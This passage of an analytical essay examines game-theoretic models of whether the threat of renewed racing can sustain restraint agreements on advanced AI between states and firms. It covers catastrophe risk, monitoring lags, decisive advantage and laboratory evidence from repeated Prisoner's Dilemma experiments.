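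If the prize W is large enough, the race is no longer a punishment. Two equal rivals who start racing together each get W(1 − d)/2. When d is 0.1, this is more than restraint is worth if W is above 2.22. The game is then Deadlock, and neither side would want the agreement.

This model treats the race as a single lottery. Its condition matches the earlier one for eliminating a rival, δpW ≤ 1, but adds a risk of catastrophe and sets δ to 1, as if governments were perfectly patient. If δ is instead 0.9 and the race lasts three years and brings no benefit until it ends, W(1 − d)δ³ is 0.98, so even a government certain to win would do slightly better by keeping to the agreement. Assuming no benefit until the end probably understates the value of racing, since companies and armed forces can use each new AI system long before anyone wins.

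### Is losing as bad as catastrophe?

Aarne and Petrie admitted that equating defeat with catastrophe was unrealistic, since a state would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. Let L be the value of losing and K the value of catastrophe. Restraint is then stable if

(1 − d)[pW + (1 − p)L] + dK < 1.

With W at 1.5 and d at 0.1, raising L from 0 to 0.3 lowers the limit on p from 0.74 to 0.68, because failing to win is now less bad for the cheater. If K is also −1, the limit rises to 0.77, so the second correction can easily outweigh the first. If K is below −3.5, no head start makes cheating worthwhile, even though the chance of catastrophe is only 10 percent.

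*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, relies on the same effect. In its model, a state that builds superintelligence while its rival holds back is certain to win, so the rival's response plays no part. What matters is how much the state would gain by winning and how much it would lose in a catastrophe, both compared with nobody building. Building alone does not pay if the chance of catastrophe is above

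gain/(gain + loss).

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent risk is enough to make a joint pause stable, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough. (The formula also confirms the corrected threshold above. When W is 1.5, winning gains 0.5 and catastrophe loses 1, which gives one third.)

The post concludes that the AI race is a Stag Hunt, a game in which each player prefers joint restraint to racing alone but would race if it expected the other to. In a Stag Hunt, a treaty needs verification but, strictly speaking, no punishment. The conclusion depends on the ratio of nine, which the post calls conservative because catastrophe could mean extinction. A commenter on the post objected that an individual leader who expects superintelligence to cure aging may see building it quickly as a matter of life and death too.

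All these formulas treat the risk as fixed, but a cheater with a long lead could slow down and take more care. Fear of catastrophe therefore deters least when the cheater expects to be far ahead. Suppose W is 1.5, p is 0.95 and d is 0.4. Cheating is then worth 0.86, less than restraint. If the cheater can cut d to 0.1 by using part of its lead for safety, without hurting its chances, cheating is worth 1.28, more than restraint. Aarne and Petrie noted that their model overstates the stability of very weak agreements for this reason.

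Also, only the catastrophe risk added by racing counts. If AI development under the agreement would itself carry a 5 percent risk, restraint is worth 0.95 instead of 1, and the limit on p in the original example falls from 0.74 to 0.70.

### When the prize stays available under restraint

In Aarne and Petrie's model, nobody wins the prize as long as both sides comply. In two other models, restraint is a slower and safer way of competing for it.

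Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modeled two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose once between racing and pausing to put safety first. One of them eventually builds superintelligence, even if both pause. A safe win is worth 1 and, if the winner takes all, a safe loss is worth 0. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control, in which case both states suffer a loss of C. Roussel and colleagues based the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of very bad outcomes.

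Racing improves a state's odds. In their baseline case, a state that races while an equal rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. Four outcomes are possible:

- *Preemption*: both race, because each fears the other's lead more than a catastrophe.
- *Trust*: joint racing and joint pausing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.
- *Subversion*: the frontrunner pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it.
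- *Safe Harmony*: both pause.

The table gives the values of C that lead to each outcome in four cases, based on their formulas. A C of 2 means catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

| Case | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, winner takes all | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | Above 8.9 |
| The same, but racing alone raises the odds only to 68% | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | – | Above 2.2 |
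| Equal rivals, loser keeps 30% of the prize | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | – | Above 5.9 |
| Frontrunner with an 88% chance if both pause, winner takes all | Below 1.4 | – | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Between equal rivals, a pause can hold only if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. For it to hold without any trust, catastrophe must be nearly nine times as bad. When one rival is clearly ahead, the laggard has more reason to cheat than the frontrunner, because the laggard will probably lose if both pause, while the frontrunner has little to gain by racing.

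The second row represents what Roussel and colleagues call greater technological uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. That label is misleading, because somebody always succeeds in their model. The row differs in how much a burst of speed improves a state's odds of winning. It is therefore better evidence that restraint is easier when racing brings only a small advantage than that doubts about superintelligence make restraint easier.

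Neither state in this model can punish the other, because both choose once, at the same time. This may make the case for a pause look weaker than it is. Between equal rivals with a C of 1, racing alone is worth 0.57, a joint pause 0.50, a joint race 0.28 and pausing alone 0.06. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both race. But if the pausing state could see its rival start and immediately join the race, cheating would be worth only 0.28, less than the 0.50 from a joint pause, and the threat to race would deter it.

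Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, did let states respond. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In their one-shot version, one of two countries is certain to build it. Racing alone pays if

(p − 0.5)M > c,

where M is how much better it is to finish first than second, and c is the expected cost of the dangers that racing creates for both. If finishing first is worth 100 points more than finishing second and racing alone raises a country's odds to 75 percent, c must be above 25 to prevent cheating.

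They then supposed that AGI arrives in each round with a fixed probability, here called h. Until it does, each country earns interim returns from ordinary AI progress. Written as T, R and P, these are the returns from racing alone, joint restraint and joint racing. Under grim trigger, restraint holds if

((1 − h)²/h)(R − P) + c > h(p − 0.5)M + (1 − h)(T − R).

The right-hand side is the cheater's gain in the round when it cheats, which comes from better odds of winning if AGI arrives in that round and a higher interim return if it does not. The left-hand side is its loss, which is the interim benefit of restraint in later rounds plus the harm from the dangers. The chance that AGI does not arrive, 1 − h, acts as a discount factor because the game ends when somebody builds AGI.

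If the interim returns are the missile payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1), M is 100 and p is 0.75, the loss from the dangers must exceed the following amounts.

| Chance that AGI arrives each round (h) | Cost needed if the rival never responds | Cost needed if the rival races from the next round on |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63 | 0 |
| 20% | 33 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 27 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 25.2 | 22.7 |

The threat of a race can sustain restraint while AGI is probably many rounds away, even if racing is perfectly safe. Once AGI is likely in the next round, the threat adds almost nothing, and only the fear of catastrophe still discourages cheating. An agreement could therefore work for years and then fail as AGI got close. It might also fail earlier than the table suggests if both countries foresaw this, as with a foreseen war of elimination.

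Two assumptions may make the threat look stronger than it is. The first, which also underlies the earlier formula for late detection, is that the cheater's lead disappears as soon as the rival responds. The second is that joint restraint has a higher payoff than joint racing in the meantime. This is plausible for missiles, which cost money and earn nothing, but faster AI development may bring in more revenue and useful technology. If the payoff from joint racing is 3.5 a round instead of 1, the cost needed at an h of 5 percent rises from 0 to about 12. Abraham and colleagues stated that restraint must have the higher payoff in the meantime, but they offered no evidence that it does.

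They also assumed that the dangers do the same harm however many countries race and for however long. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extended a model of the race to include cumulative risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, and found that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### Would winning be decisive?

The size of the prize is an input to the models. Those who expect it to be very large argue that AI may speed up AI research, with each generation of systems helping to build the next, so that a lead of a few months could grow into a huge gap in capability. The leader could then automate most labor, develop new weapons and disable its rivals' defenses. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in an influential 2024 essay that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military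 advantage".

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, questioned this. They argued that very advanced AI might dominate a rival that has only today's systems without dominating one that is slightly behind. If so, a state would need a long lead, and they gave several reasons to doubt that it could get one:

- Catching up may be easier than leading, because the returns to more computing power and data diminish and a follower can train its models on the leader's outputs.
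- Spies can steal models. On a five-level scale of security, where the fifth level can stop the best-resourced state attackers, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three.
- A rival that expects to lose can sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers.
- The faster AI improves, the likelier it is that no human controls the result, in which case no state has won.

They called none of these conclusive. AI may also improve computer security, and it may find more efficient algorithms that let a leader pull away despite the diminishing returns. As some support for the doubters, they cited work by Ding and Dafoe, who judged from earlier general-purpose technologies that AI was unlikely to bring military dominance quickly, partly because military strength depends on large numbers of weapons.

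Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also showed how their arguments change the game. They began with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for joint racing and 0 for restraint alone. They lowered the payoff for joint racing to 1 to reflect the dangers of a race, then the payoff for racing alone to 3 to reflect doubts about winning. They intended the numbers only as a ranking. If the numbers are taken literally in a repeated game, the first change lowers the discount factor needed for restraint from 0.5 to one third. The second lowers it to 0, because cheating no longer gains anything even in the first round.

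A less decisive prize does not always favor restraint, because it also makes losing less bad and so weakens the punishment. Suppose the winner and the loser of a safe race always share a total of 2, and that catastrophe is worth 0. If there is no risk of catastrophe, any head start makes cheating pay, whether the winner gets 2 or 1.2. With a 10 percent risk, cheating pays only if p, the cheater's chance of winning, is above 0.56 when the winner gets everything, 0.61 when it gets 1.5 and 0.78 when it gets 1.2. Doubts about decisive advantage therefore favor restraint only if the race is dangerous for some other reason.

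Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, instead assumed that superintelligence would be decisive. They pointed out that this requires military capability to jump very quickly, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. The new systems would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a loser that could still destroy its enemy's cities would not be at the winner's mercy.

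They then argued that the same assumptions make racing self-defeating, for three reasons. First, a nuclear-armed rival that detected the project would see it as a threat to its existence and might attack. A state could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not find out about a vast project, or thought they were likely enough to win themselves. Second, a sudden jump in capability would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the new system, and a system able to defeat the world's armies would be the worst one to lose control of. Third, whoever controlled such a system would have overwhelming power at home, which could end the democracy that an American project was supposed to protect.

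On this view, W and d rise together, whereas Aarne and Petrie let them vary separately. This is a good objection to anyone who combines an enormous prize with a small risk, but the risk may not rise fast enough to deter cheating. If winning is worth 3 and catastrophe 0, the chance of catastrophe must exceed two thirds to deter a cheater who is sure to win the race. If catastrophe is worth −5, it need only exceed a quarter. Katzke and Futerman took no position on how likely loss of control is, so they show that racing is more dangerous than its advocates suppose, but not that it would leave the cheater worse off than restraint would.

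They concluded that the situation is a trust dilemma, another name for a Stag Hunt, and illustrated it with payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for restraint alone. With these payoffs, neither state would cheat on a rival that was complying. But their paper also gives an example in which a state builds superintelligence despite the danger. The United States believes that building it carries a 10 percent chance of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, leading to either Chinese dominance or loss of control, which it considers equally disastrous. The United States therefore builds it. An agreement could change this decision without making AI any safer if it convinced the United States that the chance of China going ahead was below 10 percent.

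### How governments rate the prize and the danger

W, d and p are all beliefs, so the prospect of a race does not deter a government from cheating if it expects to win safely, even if the race would in fact ruin it.

American documents have mostly stressed the prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recount that in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and that the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI plan. Neither document proves that the government expected a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman thought the dominant view in Washington in late 2024 was still that the country should keep a general technological lead, a more modest aim that doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

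The evidence on China has changed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in July 2025 that the world was not yet in a race to AGI, and cited research by Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no good evidence in China's rhetoric or investment that it was pursuing one. A year later, Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, told a conference in Shanghai that AI was a "rare, historic opportunity". Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, read Xi's appearance as a sign that Beijing was making AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. This suggests that China places a higher value on leading in AI than before, though the speech was about economic growth and helping poorer countries and did not mention superintelligence.

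Xi also called for measures to "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. She was unsure whether Chinese leaders meant the same thing as AI safety researchers, since "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control or to a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consulting firm Eurasia Group suggested that Beijing paid little attention to the safety of the most advanced models while Chinese models lagged, and took it more seriously as they caught up. If Lu is right, a government's estimate of the danger may rise with its chance of winning, which would offset some of the temptation to cheat.

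The two governments have since discussed the danger with each other. Concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for their leaders' September meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). There the leaders agreed to a dialogue on AI, which would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the governments' nearly identical announcements, which both promise an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November the two leaders agreed that humans should make major military decisions, and that Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese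 companies at the same time.

These steps show that both governments are willing to acknowledge the danger in public. They reveal much less about how either government weighs that danger against the prize, because a government that planned to race could agree to all of them and give up almost nothing. A hotline is useful even to rivals who intend to keep competing. Accepting a limit that slowed its own best developers would be much stronger evidence that a government feared the race, but neither government accepted such a limit in these announcements.

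Roussel and colleagues argued that the perceived danger is rising and that a moratorium is therefore becoming more plausible. Much of their evidence concerns researchers and the public. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, and 61 percent of Americans in a poll that year thought AI posed risks to humanity. They also pointed to the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and to the government safety institutes that followed. This suggests that concern has reached officials, but a government can test models while racing to build them. The evidence also doesn't cover how much governments value the prize. If they have come to value it more over the same years, the case for restraint may not have improved.

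Public statements reveal even less about p. Abraham and colleagues assumed that both countries assess the race in the same way, and listed differing perceptions among the limitations of their model. The assumption matters because two governments can each believe that they are the likelier winner. If W is 2 and d is 0.1, restraint fails once a government puts its own chance above 0.56. Both could believe that cheating first would give them a 0.6 chance, and both would then have a reason to cheat. It also doesn't help much if only one of them fears a catastrophe. A government that puts W at 1.5 and d at 0.1 will comply at a p of 0.6, but a rival that puts W at 2 and d at 0.02 will cheat at any p above 0.51.

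## Can the threat hold back AI developers whose capability builds up over time?

In the models of AI races so far, either the race ends with a winner or a cheater loses its lead as soon as its rival responds. But AI developers keep releasing new systems, each built on the last, so a developer that cheats keeps what it gained. The danger also changes over time, because it depends on how far the best system's capabilities exceed people's ability to control it.

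Fudenberg and Koh (2026) put both features into one model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Their paper followed a September 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, urged developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several other American AI companies backed the idea. Fudenberg and Koh asked when firms that care only about profit could slow down without government intervention.

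### Racing past the safety threshold

Two developers each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A developer's capability is the total of its past speeds, so it never falls. Safety, the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. A disaster that permanently ends both developers' profits can strike at any moment while the more advanced developer's capability is above this level, but not otherwise. The less advanced developer adds no danger.

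Restraint in this model is *pacing*, in which both developers stay level with safety and advance at speed g. Three more numbers determine whether it pays:

- α is the rate at which a developer's own capability raises its profit.
- β is the rate at which its rival's capability lowers that profit. It is smaller than α, so both profit when both advance equally.
- The *hazard* is the rate at which disaster arrives while the leader is past safety. A hazard of 0.75 means a 53 percent chance of disaster within one unit of time.

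In this example, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5, and the hazard is the same however far the leader is past safety. The discount rate, r, is 3 per unit of time. Joint pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 0.40, for each unit of current profit. Joint racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + hazard). The table compares these with the payoffs when one developer races forever and the other only paces.

| Hazard | Racing while the rival paces | Joint pacing | Joint racing | Pacing while the rival races |
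|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 1.25 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

At a hazard of 0.25, the game is Deadlock, because both developers prefer the race to mutual restraint. At 0.75, it is a Prisoner's Dilemma. At 1.25, it is a Stag Hunt, because neither developer would race if it expected the other to hold back.

The boundaries between them are at hazards of 0.5 and 1.0. When both developers race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 here, so racing together is worth the danger if the hazard is below 0.5. A developer that races alone gets extra growth of (1 − g)α, or 1.0, because its rival does not keep up. If the hazard is above 1.0, racing is not worth the danger even against a rival that never responds.

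The hazard may also rise as the leader gets further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh therefore state their results in terms of the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make a joint race starting at the safety threshold worth the same to the developers as one with the rising hazard. It can be much lower than the hazard the race eventually reaches. In one example, one time unit of racing raises the hazard from 0 to 3.2, but the effective hazard is only 0.9, because the developers discount later dangers heavily and may not survive to face them. More patient developers give later dangers more weight, which favors pacing. If the hazard is constant, patience does not move the boundaries.

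### When is a permanent race a credible threat?

Fudenberg and Koh proved that permanent joint pacing can be sustained if and only if each developer values it at least as much as joint racing at every point. When this holds, grim trigger is enough to sustain pacing if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. In the example, the threat therefore works at any hazard from 0.5 to 1.0.

This requirement is weaker than the one in the missile example, where a cheater gained for a year before its rival could respond. Here each developer sees the other's capability at once and can immediately match any increase in speed, so cheating starts a joint race without giving the cheater a head start. At a hazard of 0.75, the threat of this race is enough to deter cheating, even though the race is only 9 percent worse than joint pacing.

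The upper limit on the hazard keeps the threat credible. Suppose a race is under way, and a developer that is ahead of its rival and level with safety considers slowing to safety's pace for two time units. If it races instead, it ends up one unit of capability higher, with 7.4 times the profit. At a hazard of 0.75, it has a 22 percent chance of surviving. Since 7.4 times 0.22 is more than 1, it keeps racing. At a hazard of 1.25, its chance of survival is 8 percent, so it does better to slow down.

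The developer that is behind has no such reason to slow down. Only the leader's capability creates danger, so the follower can race without adding to it. When the hazard is too high, the leader, usually the cheater, would therefore abandon the race. The injured developer would still race as it had threatened, but the permanent race between both developers that grim trigger requires would not happen.

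Below 0.5, no threat can sustain permanent pacing, because either developer can race and guarantee itself at least what it would get if both raced. Fudenberg and Koh showed that if developers also discount the future heavily enough, perpetual racing is the only equilibrium outcome when they start tied at the safety threshold.

### Restraint without the threat

Above the upper boundary, a plan to race from every position is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is. Fudenberg and Koh describe a rule that sustains pacing without developers having to remember who cheated. A developer that is behind races until it catches up, while one that is ahead may race a little further but then pauses or paces until its rival catches up. Once they are tied at the safety threshold, both pace.

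Under this rule, a violation leads to a period of catching up instead of a permanent race. Once the injured developer has caught up, it has no reason to keep racing, so the two need not renegotiate a punishment that hurts them both. A developer tempted to cheat holds back because going past the safe level of capability would create danger, and because it knows its rival would follow.

As long as developers see each other's progress immediately, permanent pacing does not depend on grim trigger. The catching-up rule sustains it at every hazard from 0.5 upward, while grim trigger sustains it only at hazards from 0.5 to 1.0.

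Between the boundaries, though, perpetual racing is also an equilibrium, and one developer cannot end it alone. In a numerical example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader considers slowing to the pace of safety until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps to that pace as well, both are permanently safe. If the rival races throughout, the leader gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. A leader that expects its rival to race will therefore race too, although the difference is small.

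Above the upper boundary, this trap is easier to escape. If a developer pauses when the two are tied, its rival takes the lead and has its own reason to avoid disaster. Fudenberg and Koh used this reasoning, under some further conditions, to put an upper limit on the probability of disaster in any equilibrium.

Faster safety progress favors restraint because developers give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the boundaries fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4, and developers facing a hazard of 0.75 would then need no threat. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the distance past safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the developers can.

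An agreement that would have held if signed early may also fail if the developers are already too far past the threshold where the hazard begins. At a hazard of 0.75, two tied developers will pause to let safety catch up only if the wait is less than about 0.085 time units. If the wait would be longer, even two developers that could commit to a common speed would keep racing, because they would lose growth during the pause while still exposed to the danger. The limit is this tight because the full hazard applies as soon as they pass the threshold. If the hazard started at zero and rose gradually, they would pause even when much further past the threshold.

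Grim trigger can also enforce behavior that is less safe than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh found that patient enough developers can both do better by taking turns to race, while the other waits, than by pacing. The threat of a permanent race deters either from breaking the pattern. The developers would accept a risk of disaster in return for faster growth. In the example with a hazard of 0.75, this arrangement is possible when r is below 1.25.

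### How long can cheating stay hidden?

Developers usually test and use new systems internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represented this with a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability is invisible to the rival and produces neither profit nor danger. A cheater can therefore race in secret for the length of the lag, and it keeps its lead when the rival finds out and starts racing too.

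In the example with a hazard of 0.75, cheating under a lag of L time units is worth

0.444 − 0.081e^(−2.25L).

Cheating is worth 0.364 if the rival responds with no lag, the same as a joint race, and 0.444 if the rival never responds. Joint pacing is worth 0.40, so the threat deters cheating for lags of up to about 0.27 time units. At that limit, the cheater is 0.13 units of capability ahead when its rival responds. This small lead raises its profit by 14 percent for as long as the race lasts, which is just enough to make up for the danger of racing.

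If the rival could close the gap as soon as it detected the cheating, restraint would survive a detection lag of about 0.61 time units, more than twice as long as when the lead is permanent. The earlier formula for late detection therefore overstates the lag that restraint can survive when a technology builds on itself.

The table gives the longest lag that still deters cheating at other hazards, and for developers with a lower discount rate.

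| Hazard | Longest lag if r = 3 | Longest lag if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 2.03 |
| 1.0 or more | Any | Any |

When racing is only slightly too dangerous to be worthwhile, restraint needs almost immediate detection. As the danger grows, developers can tolerate longer lags, and from 1.0 upward they can tolerate any lag, because each would pace even if it could never see what the other was doing. Monitoring therefore matters most at intermediate levels of danger. Below them it cannot produce permanent restraint, and above them restraint does not depend on it. (With a lag, joint racing also remains an equilibrium at every level of danger, so developers still have to expect restraint from each other.)

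These lags are hard to convert into months. In the example, profits multiply by 2.7 in each time unit of a joint race. If a time unit were two years, the limit of 0.27 would be about six months. But a discount rate of 3 would then mean valuing next year's profit at less than a quarter of this year's, and most firms and governments are far more patient than that. We can't just set r to a realistic figure, because the model requires it to exceed the growth rate of profits in a joint race. The calculation is more useful for understanding what makes a lag tolerable than for estimating how many months a real agreement could allow.

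The assumption that hidden systems do nothing until deployment is also questionable. A developer can use an unreleased system to speed up its own research, so its lead could grow faster than in the model, and the tolerable lag would be shorter. A hidden system could also cause a disaster before anybody outside the company knew the system existed. Fudenberg and Koh concluded that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator working inside the company. That conclusion would be stronger if hidden systems were useful to the cheater.

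### When stopping is permanent

Two months earlier, the same economists had studied a race in which neither firm could threaten to resume racing. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of two firms advances at a fixed speed until it stops, after which it can never restart. In its August revision, *Racing to Ruin* justifies this assumption by arguing that a firm that has abandoned development may find it very costly to rebuild its teams and infrastructure. In the model, only further development creates danger, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped. Each firm keeps earning profits from what it has already built.

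A firm that has stopped cannot punish a rival for continuing development. Restraint depends on each firm wanting to stop if the other does. This is enough to limit the race when firms see each other's decisions immediately. At some point, development becomes so dangerous that a firm would stop even if its rival's technology stayed at its current level. Neither firm goes past this point in any equilibrium, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

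If the news takes time to arrive, stopping first is risky because the other firm keeps advancing, which reduces the first firm's profits and prolongs the danger. In the paper's main example, for each unit of current profit, a firm gets 10 if both stop at once, 1.18 if both race forever, and 0.74 if it stops but its rival never does. Racing forever can be an equilibrium if the average delay is more than 15 time units. That is a long delay, since a race in the example lasts only one time unit on average before disaster. Ending the danger is so valuable that stopping first is worthwhile even if the rival has only a 6 percent chance of getting the news in time.

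The problem gets harder when each firm suspects that its rival might be irrational and never stop whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh call the belief that the rival is rational "trust", and found three zones:

- *Low trust*: neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- *Medium trust*: two outcomes are possible. Rational firms may all stop at once, or nobody may ever stop.
- *High trust*: stopping at once is still possible, and rational firms are unlikely to race forever. If the odds that the rival is rational are twice the minimum for this zone, two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most one quarter.

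Faster monitoring can move firms from medium trust to low trust. Suppose two firms are due to stop at the same time, and one thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, which means odds of about 0.09. The firm could keep going until it receives proof that the rival has stopped. If the rival never stops, waiting for proof leaves the firm better off by 0.44, the difference between 1.18 and 0.74. If the rival does stop, waiting leaves the firm worse off because it spends longer in danger. With an average delay of 3.3 time units, that loss is 5.6, or 0.50 when multiplied by the odds. This is more than 0.44, so the firm stops as planned. With an average delay of one time unit, the loss falls to 3.1, or 0.28 when multiplied by the odds, and the firm prefers to wait for proof. Its rival reasons in the same way, so neither stops.

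Even faster monitoring solves the problem, because it is then worth stopping first and relying on a rational rival to follow quickly. At odds of 0.09, the firms can stop together if the average delay is more than about 2.3 time units. They never stop if it is between 0.56 and 2.3, and stopping first becomes worthwhile if it is below 0.56.

In this example, better monitoring does harm only when each firm thinks the chance that its rival is rational is between about 7 and 12 percent. The distrust required depends on how much the firms value the future. If the discount rate is 1 instead of 0.1, permanent safety is worth much less to them, and the range becomes about 31 to 48 percent. Somewhat better monitoring could then leave firms worse off even if each thinks the other is only slightly more likely than not to ignore a pause.

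This effect depends on firms being unable to restart once they stop. A developer that can resume loses little by pausing first, because it can start again as soon as it sees its rival racing. Fudenberg and Koh noted that if firms could restart, the threat to do so might support stopping earlier than in their model. The threat might also sustain races beyond the point where both firms would otherwise have stopped, since threats can enforce bad outcomes as well as good ones. An AI agreement that temporarily limited training of new models would preserve the threat to resume. Dismantling laboratories or chip factories would weaken it, unless both sides did so in small steps that each could check.

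The answer also depends on whether the danger from existing systems eventually ends after developers stop. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, it persists after both firms have stopped. A higher level of danger then makes the race longer, because firms that already expect a disaster have less to lose by continuing. Only the growth of the danger restrains them. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, existing systems also remain dangerous during a pause, but safety eventually catches up and removes the danger. A higher danger favors restraint in this model because developers have a future worth protecting. If people do not expect safety research to catch up, the more pessimistic result from *Racing to Ruin* is closer to their situation.

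### From firms to states

Fudenberg and Koh suggest in both papers that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The credibility condition carries over in general terms. A government will carry out a threat to race only if, in its view, the gains from staying in the race outweigh the danger it would avoid by slowing down. Governments may reach this limit sooner than firms, because firms in these models lose only their future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh noted that restraint would be easier to support if developers also cared about the harm to everyone else. A state that cared about its citizens' lives might therefore comply without any threat, but its own threat to resume a dangerous race would be less believable for the same reason.

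The effect of a lead is much less likely to carry over to AI. In both papers, a lead raises the leader's profit and lowers the follower's, but the follower always survives, keeps earning and can go on racing, so the injured side can always punish the cheater. If a large enough lead let a state eliminate its rival, the threat would fail, as it does in wars of elimination. The longest tolerable lag would also be shorter than calculated. In the example, a lag of 0.27 time units gives the cheater a lead of 0.13. If a lead of 0.1 were enough to eliminate the rival, monitoring would have to reveal cheating within 0.2 time units just to prevent such a lead. The boundary above which restraint needs no threat would also be higher, because winning would be worth more than a larger share of the profits.

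These models do not show which kind of prize AI offers. A gradual advantage like the one in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is a reasonable first approximation if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right to doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. But if a small lead is decisive, the lottery models are more accurate, even though they leave out how capability builds up.

The assumption that only the leader creates danger also makes restraint look easier. Under this assumption, a follower can catch up at full speed without putting anyone at risk, which is why the memoryless rule works. In the one-shot model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, a follower that races to overtake a cautious leader may win and then lose control of what it has built. A real follower in a hurry might take similar risks, which would give the leader less reason to wait for it.

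Finally, both developers in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* know exactly where the safety threshold is and how fast it is moving. Two governments would probably disagree about this. One might believe its own development was keeping pace with safety while the other believed it was racing ahead, and a strict grim trigger would then turn an honest disagreement into a permanent race. The model has no false alarms, so it can't be used to estimate how much less danger the threat would prevent if such disagreements occurred.

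## Does the threat work in experiments and in past arms agreements?

Experimenters can set the payoffs, the chance of another round and what each player sees, so experiments can show whether people hold back because they expect retaliation. This is hard to tell from how governments behave. But the stakes in experiments are tiny, and the players are mostly students or online workers.

### Repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas

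Experimenters can't run a game forever, so after each round they continue it with a fixed probability that the players know. This probability serves as the discount factor δ. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices.

The first experiments, in the 1970s and 1980s, gave the theory only weak support. In a 1978 experiment, cooperation rose from 19 to 36 percent when the chance of another round rose from about 10 to 90 percent. But those subjects played each version of the game only once. In later experiments, subjects played the whole game many times, usually with a new partner each time, and the chance of another round had a larger effect on cooperation as they gained experience.

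The table uses Dal Bó and Fréchette's statistical estimates to predict the share of people who would hold back in the first round under the missile payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0).

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 24% | 14% |
| 50% | 51% | 43% | 43% |
| 90% | 58% | 63% | 75% |

The prospect of future rounds strongly affects how experienced players behave but hardly affects beginners. This makes the experiments harder to apply to arms control, because a government may negotiate with a particular rival only a few times in a generation. Government analysts can work out the consequences in advance, but the best laboratory evidence that the threat works comes from people who have played the game more than a dozen times.

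A longer game might encourage cooperation for reasons other than retaliation. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó therefore compared games that ended at random with games of a known length. Theory predicts more cooperation when players don't know which round is the last, and Dal Bó found this even when both kinds of game had the same expected length. This is some of the best evidence that the prospect of later punishment matters.

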